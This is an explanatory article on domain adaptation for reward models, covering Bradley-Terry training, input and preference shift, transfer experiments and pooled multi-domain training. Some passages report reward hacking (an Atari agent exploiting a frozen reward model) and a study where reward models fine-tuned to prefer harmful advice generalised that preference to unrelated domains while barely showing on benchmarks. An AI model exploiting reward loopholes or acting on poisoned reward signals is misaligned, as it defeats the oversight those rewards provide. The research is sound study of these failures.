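# Domain adaptation for reward models trained on preference data from several domains

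## Reward models, preference data and shifts between domains

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single score and is trained to score responses higher when people prefer them. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model takes the place of human raters in this last step because they could not read every response generated.

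The text that a reward model has to score often differs from the text that people compared. A developer may have many English comparisons but want a model that works in Korean, or have ratings of short arguments but need to judge whole essays. Domain adaptation methods transfer what a model has learned from one source of data to another. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early account of why this is difficult. They noted that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on, yet a reward model has to be accurate on behaviour that nobody has rated. They were unsure what a principled solution would look like.

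### How a reward model works

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. A language model turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its last layer uses those vectors to predict the next token. To make a reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually attach a small linear layer, called the head. The model processes the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together, and the head turns the vector at the final token into a single score, $r(x,y)$.

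The training data are preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred (chosen, $y^+$) and one as not (rejected, $y^-$). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two scores to the probability that a judge picks the first response:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

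Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 gives a probability of about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the model had scored them the other way round, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Wrongly ordered pairs have a stronger effect on this adjustment because the loss is steeper for them. Its slope with respect to the score difference is −0.69 for the wrongly ordered pair and −0.31 for the correctly ordered one. According to Lambert, developers most often go through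 the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Since both responses in a pair share a prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and the loss does not set a common zero point across domains. For example, a reward model could score every Korean answer ten points below every English one without penalty, because no preference pair compares a Korean answer with an English one.

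The scores a reward model learns also depend on which pairs are in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average gap (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, and the model can represent those scores, the best fit recovers the probabilities for the pairs in the data. If no such scores exist, for instance because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit is the closest approximation that scores allow. In both cases, a pair that never occurs in the data has zero weight. The model still scores both responses, but no term in the loss compares the difference between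 those scores with people's preferences.

The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy doesn't measure margins, so a pair scored 0.41 and 0.40 counts as much as one with a wide gap. An accuracy of 1.0 isn't always possible, because annotators disagree. If seven annotators in ten prefer one answer and the dataset records the choice of one annotator at random, the best possible model is right 70% of the time on that pair. Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found substantive disagreement over the better response in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair.

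### Domains, input shift and preference shift

A domain is a source of preference data with its own prompts, response styles, annotators and labelling rules. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds dataset artefacts, which are accidental regularities that a model can learn.

Real datasets differ on all of these counts. Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 preferences over human-written comments from 18 Reddit forums. No annotator labelled them; according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than its rival but earned a higher score. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for helpful and harmless dialogue, language models wrote the responses and people chose between them. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*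 (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, reports that UltraFeedback has AI-generated feedback instead of human choices and that PRISM records who each user is.

The experimenter partly decides where one domain ends and the next begins. Le and colleagues treat whole datasets as domains, but one could equally treat each Reddit forum as a domain. The source domain is the one that supplies the preference labels, and the target domain is the one where the reward model must work.

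Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three distributions, which makes it easy to see what can change between source and target:

$$\Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot \Pr(\text{label} \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

To produce preference data, an annotator chooses between two responses to a prompt. Input shift is a change in the prompts or responses while the standard for choosing between them stays the same. Preference shift is a change in that standard, so that the same pair of responses would be ranked differently.

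A legal-advice question asked in both English and Korean is an example of input shift. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) created this shift by using a translation model to translate Reddit questions and their preferred and non-preferred answers. The words change, but the preferences stay the same by construction, because the answer that Reddit users voted up in English remains the preferred answer in Korean. A translated test set therefore cannot show whether actual Korean speakers, asked about Korean law, might want something different from a lawyer's reply than Reddit users do.

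Input shift can come from the prompts or the responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, set up one test of each. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had another language model write new responses.

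Preference shift can occur even when the text stays the same. Suppose one group of annotators likes thorough answers and another likes short ones, and both compare the same long and short answers to a question. A reward model trained on the first group's choices gives the long answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. This ranking is right for the first group, with a loss of 0.37, but wrong for the second, with a loss of 1.17, and more data from the first group will make the model more confident in it. Fitting one model to equal numbers of labels from both groups does not help on this pair either, because the average loss is lowest when the two answers score the same.

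Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the annotator disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one example, annotators split over two answers, one of 356 words and one of 53, to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Standard Bradley-Terry models predict about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where all annotators agree. Even on pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 on pairs with a clear winner.

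These are disagreements between individuals inside one dataset. They become preference shift between domains when the annotators of two datasets lean in opposite directions, and there is some evidence that this happens. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, but lower it in HH-RLHF. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, whereas HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that deflect unethical requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar difference, in that the annotations in MultiPref and PRISM favour polite responses but LMArena-style votes do not appear to.

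Findings like these are weaker evidence of preference shift than they look, because the datasets contain different prompts. The same person may enjoy a joke under a Reddit post and dislike it in reply to a medical worry without any change in their standard. To establish preference shift in the strict sense, different groups have to judge the same pairs, as the annotators did in the necklace case.

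Accuracy alone cannot distinguish input shift from preference shift, because both can push it below 0.5, the level expected by chance. Under preference shift, this can happen because the model consistently applies the wrong standard. Under input shift, accuracy would probably drift towards 0.5 as the inputs become unfamiliar, but it can fall lower if the model relies on a feature that is misleading in the target domain. For example, if longer answers happened to be better in the source domain, the model may have learned to reward length, which would lead it to repeatedly prefer the worse response in a target domain full of padded answers.

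### Why the target domain lacks labels

Preference labels are hard to obtain in many domains, so collecting them in every target domain is often impractical. Wu and Choudhury point out that preference data are plentiful in English but scarce or absent in low-resource languages, and that rating a summary is easier than rating a full-length article. Labelling in specialist fields requires specialists. Leike and colleagues list tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate without help, such as machine code, or the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear late.

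The other cause is the training itself, which changes the language model whose responses people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it does so on the optimised model's responses. If the language model starts to use a style, length or loophole that was rare in the comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate, and optimisation pushes the language model towards responses for which extrapolation yields a high score.

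Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the score the reward model gave the agent rose while its actual game score collapsed. Collecting fresh feedback during training reduces the problem because people can correct loopholes as they appear, but it requires repeated annotation. Wu and Choudhury propose treating the changing language model as another case of domain adaptation, with the original comparisons as the source domain and the model's latest responses as the target.

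Leike and colleagues deliberately left out the question of whose preferences a system should follow, so their problem statement is about input shift. Researchers took up preference shift later, and it is still hard for current systems. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well 24 recent reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The best reached 49.27% in Best-of-N accuracy, which measures how often a model picks the right response out of several candidates. Random guessing would score below 50% with more than two candidates.

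### What a developer can do with the data at hand

The choice of method depends mostly on what data is available from the target domain. To estimate how much adaptation could help, researchers compare the adapted model with a source-only model and an oracle, which is trained with the target labels withheld from the adapted model. In Wu and Choudhury's Korean legal-advice test, the source-only model reached an accuracy of 0.60 and the oracle 0.69, so adaptation could gain about nine percentage points. The oracle's accuracy is also a rough indication of how noisy the labels are. On CValues, a Chinese safety dataset, the oracle reached 1.00, so an accuracy of 0.69 would be poor there.

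A developer with no target data can only influence how the model learns from the source data. The suitable methods are forms of regularisation, which add a term to the loss to discourage the model from fitting quirks of that data. Le and colleagues, for example, penalise the network when its internal vectors move far from those of the original language model, on the theory that the original vectors contain much that is useful in any domain.

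The target domain often has plenty of text but no labels. For example, Korean questions and answers are easy to find even if nobody has ranked them. Unsupervised domain adaptation means training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. One option is to keep training the network to predict target text. Another is to align the domains, adjusting the network until its vectors for source and target texts overlap, usually by reducing a measure such as the Wasserstein distance (the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other). The same situation arises during RLHF, when the language model produces unlimited responses but no labels.

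Regularisation and alignment both assume that the source and target domains share one standard of preference. Unlabelled text can show that the inputs have changed, but it does not show what the target annotators would choose, so it cannot be used to detect or correct a preference shift.

With a small labelled target set, the developer can fine-tune a source-trained model on the new labels, or use them to set data weights that make the more relevant source examples count for more in the loss. Even before any training, the labels are useful as a test. On 100 pairs, an accuracy near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect that a model is ranking the target pairs backwards, but far too imprecise to distinguish a method that scores 0.68 from one that scores 0.70.

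The obvious approach for developers with labels from several domains is pooled training, which fits one reward model to all the data, with or without weighting it. This suits domains that have different inputs but judge responses by the same standard. Movva and colleagues warn that when the standards conflict, the preferences in the mixture may cancel out or affect the language model in unexpected ways.

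## Tests of transfer when no target data are used

The simplest test of whether a reward model works in a new domain is to train it on one preference dataset and measure its accuracy on another, without adaptation. That accuracy is the baseline any adaptation method has to beat.

Le and colleagues ran such tests on six datasets. Three cover helpfulness: Anthropic Helpful (the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF), HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The other three, Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, cover harmlessness. They trained on each dataset in turn, then tested on its held-out pairs and on the two other datasets in the same category.

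The study mainly concerned weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model supervises a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems that outperform them. A teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from half the training data with its original labels. It then labelled each pair in the other half with a probability that one response is better, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned to match those probabilities. The experiment covered two model families, Llama and Qwen, with three random seeds each.

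### Gains at home and abroad

Three measures compare the student with its teacher. Let $A_w(S,T)$ be the accuracy on domain $T$ of a teacher trained on domain $S$, and $A_m(S,T)$ the accuracy of its student. Then

$$\text{gain at home} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{gain abroad} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{net transfer score} = \text{gain abroad} - \max(0,\, -\text{gain at home})$$

The net transfer score is the student's gain on the target domain minus any loss relative to its teacher on the source domain. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful.

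| Model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Anthropic Helpful accuracy | Gain at home | Gain abroad | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1B) | 74.03 | 52.96 | – | – | – |
| Student, plain training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Student, confidence-based | 71.91 | 61.02 | −2.12 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.36 | 62.91 | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
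| 8B model, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 5.31 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Confidence-based training adds a loss term that encourages confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's errors. The student gained 8.06 points outside its training domains (61.02 vs. 52.96) but lost 2.12 within them (71.91 vs. 74.03), for a net score of 5.94. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model picks the final label.

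The net score suits a developer who needs the model in both domains. A developer who cared only about Anthropic Helpful would choose SEAM, which has the highest accuracy on that domain despite its poor net score. Accuracy can also remain mediocre after a large gain outside the training domain. The teacher was barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, so a student eight points better still gets only about 61% of the pairs right, compared with 72.64% for an 8B Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels.

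### What a change of dataset costs

Le and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy lost on a new dataset comes from the weak teacher. They compared 8B models trained on original labels and found that a model trained on the source dataset was on average 5.22 points less accurate on the target than one trained on the target itself. Replacing the original source labels with the teacher's labels lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points under plain training and 0.23 under ANCHOR. The mismatch between datasets therefore reduced accuracy much more than the teacher's mistakes did.

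Calculated from the published accuracies, the gap is much larger for the helpfulness datasets (about 8.4 points) than for the harmlessness datasets (2.0). In some cases it reverses. The Llama model trained on RAIL's labels scored 96.48% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels scored 89.28%, although RAIL is the smaller dataset. Usually, though, the model trained on the same dataset as the test does best. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports this result in most cases across a grid of training and test sets drawn from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs.

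None of these comparisons isolates the cause of a drop, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. The labels also differ. Anthropic's annotators made a binary choice, whereas HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several annotators. UltraFeedback derives its labels from GPT-4's ratings on several dimensions, PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses, and RAIL applies a set of responsible-AI criteria. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 could fall almost 12 points short on Anthropic Helpful because of unfamiliar text, a different standard of preference, or both. Le and colleagues acknowledge this and call the change a compound shift.

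Pukdee and colleagues examined one individual cause, coverage, meaning how well the training data connect the responses that the test compares. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Stanford Human Preferences and tested them on UltraFeedback. The models trained on the first two datasets learned reasonably wide score margins, but their training data had much lower coverage of the test comparisons, and they did worse than the model trained on Stanford Human Preferences. This fits their theory that good transfer needs both wide margins and coverage, although three training sets are only limited evidence of a relationship.

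Zhou and Li focused on differences in preference. Their benchmark has 1,097 items across chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with two paraphrases of each prompt because users word the same preference in different ways. Best-of-N accuracies on the benchmark are low, which suggests that differences in preference are a serious part of the problem, although these accuracies are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracies.

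### ANCHOR: a penalty on drift

Le and colleagues call their penalty for moving away from the original model's internal vectors Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR). It works as follows:

1. Before training starts, make a copy of the pretrained 8B model and freeze it.
2. Run each prompt and response through both the student and the frozen copy.
3. At every token of the response, measure how far apart the two models' hidden states are. Ignore the prompt tokens.
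4. Add the average squared distance to the loss, so that the student has to fit the teacher's labels without moving further than it needs to.

For a response with token positions $R$ and hidden states of length $d$, the distance is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\big\lVert h_t(x,y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the student's hidden state at token $t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's. The loss for a pair with responses $y^a$ and $y^b$ is

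$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda\big[D(x,y^a)+D(x,y^b)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability that $y^a$ is better, $p$ is the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments use the final layer and a $\lambda$ of 0.0001. In a representative run, the additional pass through the frozen copy lengthened training by about 14%. The finished reward model doesn't use the copy, so running it takes no extra compute.

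ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the three other training methods, but this count overstates its performance on target domains. The comparisons consist of 12 source-domain gains, 24 target-domain gains and 24 net transfer scores. ANCHOR students never scored below their teachers on source domains, so their net transfer scores equal their target-domain gains, and the count includes each target-domain result twice. On target accuracy alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of 24 cases, SEAM in 7, plain training in 4 and confidence-based training in 2. ANCHOR scored an average of 5.45 points below a model trained on the target's original labels, compared with 6.37 points below for plain training.

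An average improvement of just under a point is useful for a change that requires so little, but individual wins are weak evidence. The test sets contain between 915 and 2,332 pairs, so a single accuracy in the helpfulness tests has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. Seven of ANCHOR's 36 published gains also differ by up to 0.9 points from the gains calculated from its accuracy table. The HelpSteer3 results used here match the table.

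The clearest failure occurred with Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3. The ANCHOR student improved on its teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but on Anthropic Helpful it scored 56.82% against the teacher's 59.43%, a net transfer score of −2.61. Better labels would not have fixed this, because the 8B Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 58.40%. SEAM's student scored 67.63% on the same test, but it lost 11.59 points on HelpSteer3. SEAM's labels depend partly on principles that the pretrained model wrote, which may have made the student less tied to HelpSteer3's standard.

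Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with several other restraints on training, using the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. Stopping early improved on plain training by 3.80 points on Anthropic Helpful and 6.26 on UltraFeedback. Penalizing changes to the model's weights gave gains of 4.16 and 9.03, and ANCHOR, which penalizes changes to the hidden states instead, gave 8.19 and 7.93. Staying near the pretrained model therefore seems to help in general, but the best way to do so depends on the target.

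### Preserving the ability to write text

ANCHOR has a predecessor that preserves pretrained features by a different route. The reward head starts training with random values. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argued that training through this random head distorts the features underneath it. They kept the language model's original output layer, which developers normally remove, next to the reward head, with both reading the same hidden states, and minimised

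$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The reward term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked most reliably, the text term trains the output layer to assign a high probability to the chosen response, so the hidden states must remain useful for generating text as well as for scoring it. The method needs no extra data because the preference pairs already contain the chosen responses.

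The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested it on held-out pairs and on two other sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). The accuracies are percentages.

| Training | Pairs | Unified-Feedback (home) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
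|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features frozen | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three models | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on test data from the training distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With a tenth of the data, it added 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. Regularisation matters more when there are fewer pairs, presumably because a model is more likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. An ensemble, which averages or takes the minimum of several models' scores, did slightly better on MT-Bench but requires training three models.

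The frozen model was the least accurate on all three tests, so pretrained features need some adjustment before they can predict preferences well. This is compatible with ANCHOR, which allows limited adjustment.

Later work proposed other explanations for poor transfer. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* traces it to large variation in the hidden states, which produces uneven scores. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that standard training widens the score gap between chosen and rejected responses without accounting for the prompt. A model could then learn what a good response usually looks like without learning to judge whether it answers the prompt.

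### Which cues carry over

A reward model can appear to transfer well even when it has learned the wrong criterion for judging responses. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) constructed 69 distribution shifts, each with a source and a target dataset. In nearly all of them, the better response is the one that follows the instruction, so most of the shifts change the inputs but not the standard for judging responses. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks, correctly judged 84% of answers to US history questions.

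Clymer and colleagues also wrote targets designed to expose particular mistakes. In one, the prompt offers the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. The models also tended to favour answers containing common misconceptions. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to recognise responses resembling internet text rather than to assess whether the instruction had been followed.

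The reward model agreed on 70% of the target examples with a simple rule that picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one to which the pretrained language model assigns the higher probability per token. The reward model's average accuracy was only 66%. The overlap between its mistakes and the rule's was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how well the rule worked in the source domain. A stronger correlation would be expected if the model had learned low perplexity as a shortcut from the source data, so the reason for the resemblance remains unclear.

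The researchers selected 15 varied shifts for a benchmark, all of which standard fine-tuning had handled badly. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, averaged 94% accuracy on data like its training data but did little better than the perplexity rule in the new domains. Mass Mean Shift, which uses a direction in the model's internal representation to separate good responses from bad ones, scored only 86% on data like its training data. It transferred better than LoRA, though it was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. LoRA transferred badly partly because of how the researchers chose the shifts, but the results still show that a developer cannot choose between the two methods by their accuracy on data like the training data.

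The form of the reward model also affects which cues it uses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model still contains an implicit one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

An implicit reward model gives a response a high score if training has made it more probable under the language model than under the starting model. An explicit reward model has a separate head that outputs the score. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and votes from a chatbot arena, then tested each on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on data from the training domain, and in more than 90% of those on other datasets. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Explicit models were also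 more accurate in the controlled tests of new prompts and new responses.

Lin and colleagues took this as a general weakness of implicit reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) narrowed the claim in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained implicit and explicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were more robust when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

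The difference follows from how training changes the score of a response the model has not seen. If the hidden states stay fixed, one small training step on a pair changes an explicit model's score for a new prompt $\bar{x}$ and response $\bar{y}$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \propto \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

The score rises if the new response's hidden state $h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}}$ is more closely aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. Since hidden states partly encode meaning, the score of a paraphrase of a good answer tends to rise too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses share tokens, and making one wording more probable can make another wording of the same answer less probable. In a small experiment with handwritten statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds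 of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance.

These results favour an explicit reward model for a developer moving to a new language, but not for one moving from chat to mathematics or code.

### When a preference spreads too far

The experiments so far aim to increase transfer, but harmful preferences can transfer too. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two strong reward models on pairs from a single advice domain, either medical or financial, with the harmful response marked as preferred. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher in their advice tests. It did so in an average of 86.0% of pairs after medical training and 97.3% after financial training, across seven domains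 it had not trained on, including law, careers and home safety.

The preference for harmful responses also extended to open-ended questions unrelated to advice in the training domain, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these questions, the model favoured the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. A control model, trained in the same way to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, did so in 0.1% of pairs. However, the control preferred harmful responses in 9.5% of the advice pairs. This may be partly because the politer answers in its training data tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test were often more reassuring.

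The problem was only faintly visible on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. Its safety score fell more, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but did not collapse. Most configurations are single runs on synthetic preference pairs, so the exact percentages could change. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with the altered rewards, so it is unknown how much of the harmful preference such a model would acquire.

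## Experiments that pool labelled data from several domains

A developer with preference labels in several domains can train a separate reward model for each domain or one pooled model on all the labels. A pooled model is simpler to run, because there is no need to choose which model scores a new prompt, and it may learn something in one domain that helps in another. The risk is negative transfer, in which training on one domain lowers accuracy in another.

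Most experiments on pooling add labels from other domains to each domain's own, so the pooled model trains on more data than the models it is compared with. A developer who already owns all the labels can use the results to decide whether to combine them. But the results don't show whether the variety of domains helped, since the same number of extra labels from the original domain might have helped more. Testing that requires keeping the total number of labels fixed.

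### A worked example with two domains

Suppose a tutoring site and a customer-service desk both collect comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. Students prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and customers prefer the shorter one in 80%. The reward model is very simple: its score is a weight $w$ times the length of the answer, and the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of length. If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs comes from the tutoring site, the longer answer wins in a share

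$$q = 0.8\,\alpha + 0.2\,(1-\alpha)$$

of all pairs. The average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly this share, so $\sigma(w) = q$ and $w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| Training | $w$ | Tutoring loss | Tutoring accuracy | Customer-service loss | Customer-service accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1.39 and −1.39 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
| Pooled, half from each domain | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
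| Pooled, 90% tutoring | 1.05 | 0.51 | 80% | 1.14 | 20% |

If each domain supplies half the pairs, the two preferences cancel and the model can only guess. If 90% of the pairs come from the tutoring site, that domain dominates the average loss. Overall accuracy is then 74%, only six points below that of the separate models, but the model misranks 80% of the customer-service pairs. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. Weighting the data, whether by hand or with learned weights, changes $w$ but cannot bring both domains to 80% accuracy, because $w$ cannot be both positive and negative.

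Real reward models are less restricted. They take the prompt as input, so they can learn to reward length in answers about algebra and penalise it in answers about refunds. Pooling is therefore most likely to fail in this way when the domain can't be inferred from the text, such as when two groups of annotators judged the same prompts. It can also fail when the smaller domain has too few pairs for the network to learn the exception.

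### Pooled models against single-domain models

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, compared pooled and single-domain training on vision-to-code tasks, in which a model receives a picture of a chart, a table or an SVG drawing (a graphic stored as code) and writes code or markup that reproduces it. The reward model, Visual-ERM, compares the original picture with the reproduction, lists the errors and grades each by severity. The reward falls as total severity rises.

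Visual-ERM is a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text before a score is calculated. It learned from lists of errors annotated by GPT-5-mini, so the experiment does not test the Bradley-Terry loss directly. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on 104,000 chart, 125,000 table and 111,000 SVG examples, and then on all three sets together.

The test set contains 1,335 picture pairs. The table gives strict-matching F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model flags. The last column is the published overall score, which is not a simple average of the other three.

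| Training data | Charts | Tables | SVG | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Charts only | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Tables only | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 | 31.7 |
| SVG only | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 | 17.5 |
| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 42.1 |

The single-domain models transferred poorly. The chart model scored 17.2 on tables, better than the original model but far below the table model's 53.6. Pooling the data lowered the score by 0.2 points on charts and raised it by 2.8 on tables and 1.9 on SVG drawings. It also improved the correlation between the predicted and true total severity in all three domains, including an increase from 68.8 to 74.8 on tables. This correlation matters because the reward is calculated from the total.

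Liu, Ding and colleagues attribute the gains to errors that the domains share, such as misread text in both tables and charts. But the pooled model also had 340,000 examples, about three times as many as each single-domain model, and they did not train a pooled model on the smaller number. Part or all of the gain could therefore come from the extra training. The experiment does show that adding the other two domains did almost no harm. The pooled model was also a slightly better training signal for table parsing. It raised the trained model's average score from 76.8 to 79.5, while the reward model trained only on tables raised it to 78.6.

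Charts, tables and drawings are judged by much the same standard, since a good reproduction of any of them matches the original. Pooling was less successful for mathematics, code and safety, which have less in common. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares specialist and pooled generative reward models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model and trained by reinforcement learning. Each score in the table is an average accuracy over four test sets, in percent.

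| Model | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| Separate specialists | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 |
| Pooled method, mathematics only | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Pooled method, mathematics and code | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Pooled method, all three domains | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |
| One model distilled from the specialists | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 |

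Mathematics and code data each slightly improved results in the other domain. Adding code data raised mathematics accuracy by 0.84 points, and the model trained only on mathematics was already 5.64 points better at code than the original model. However, training on mathematics alone lowered safety accuracy by 3.66 points, and adding safety data later lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.95 points.

The pooled model finished 5.15 points below the mathematics specialist, but mixing domains accounts for only about two or three points of that gap. The pooled method was already 3.04 points behind when it trained on mathematics alone. The loss from mixing could come from a conflict between the domains or simply from mathematics receiving a smaller share of the training.

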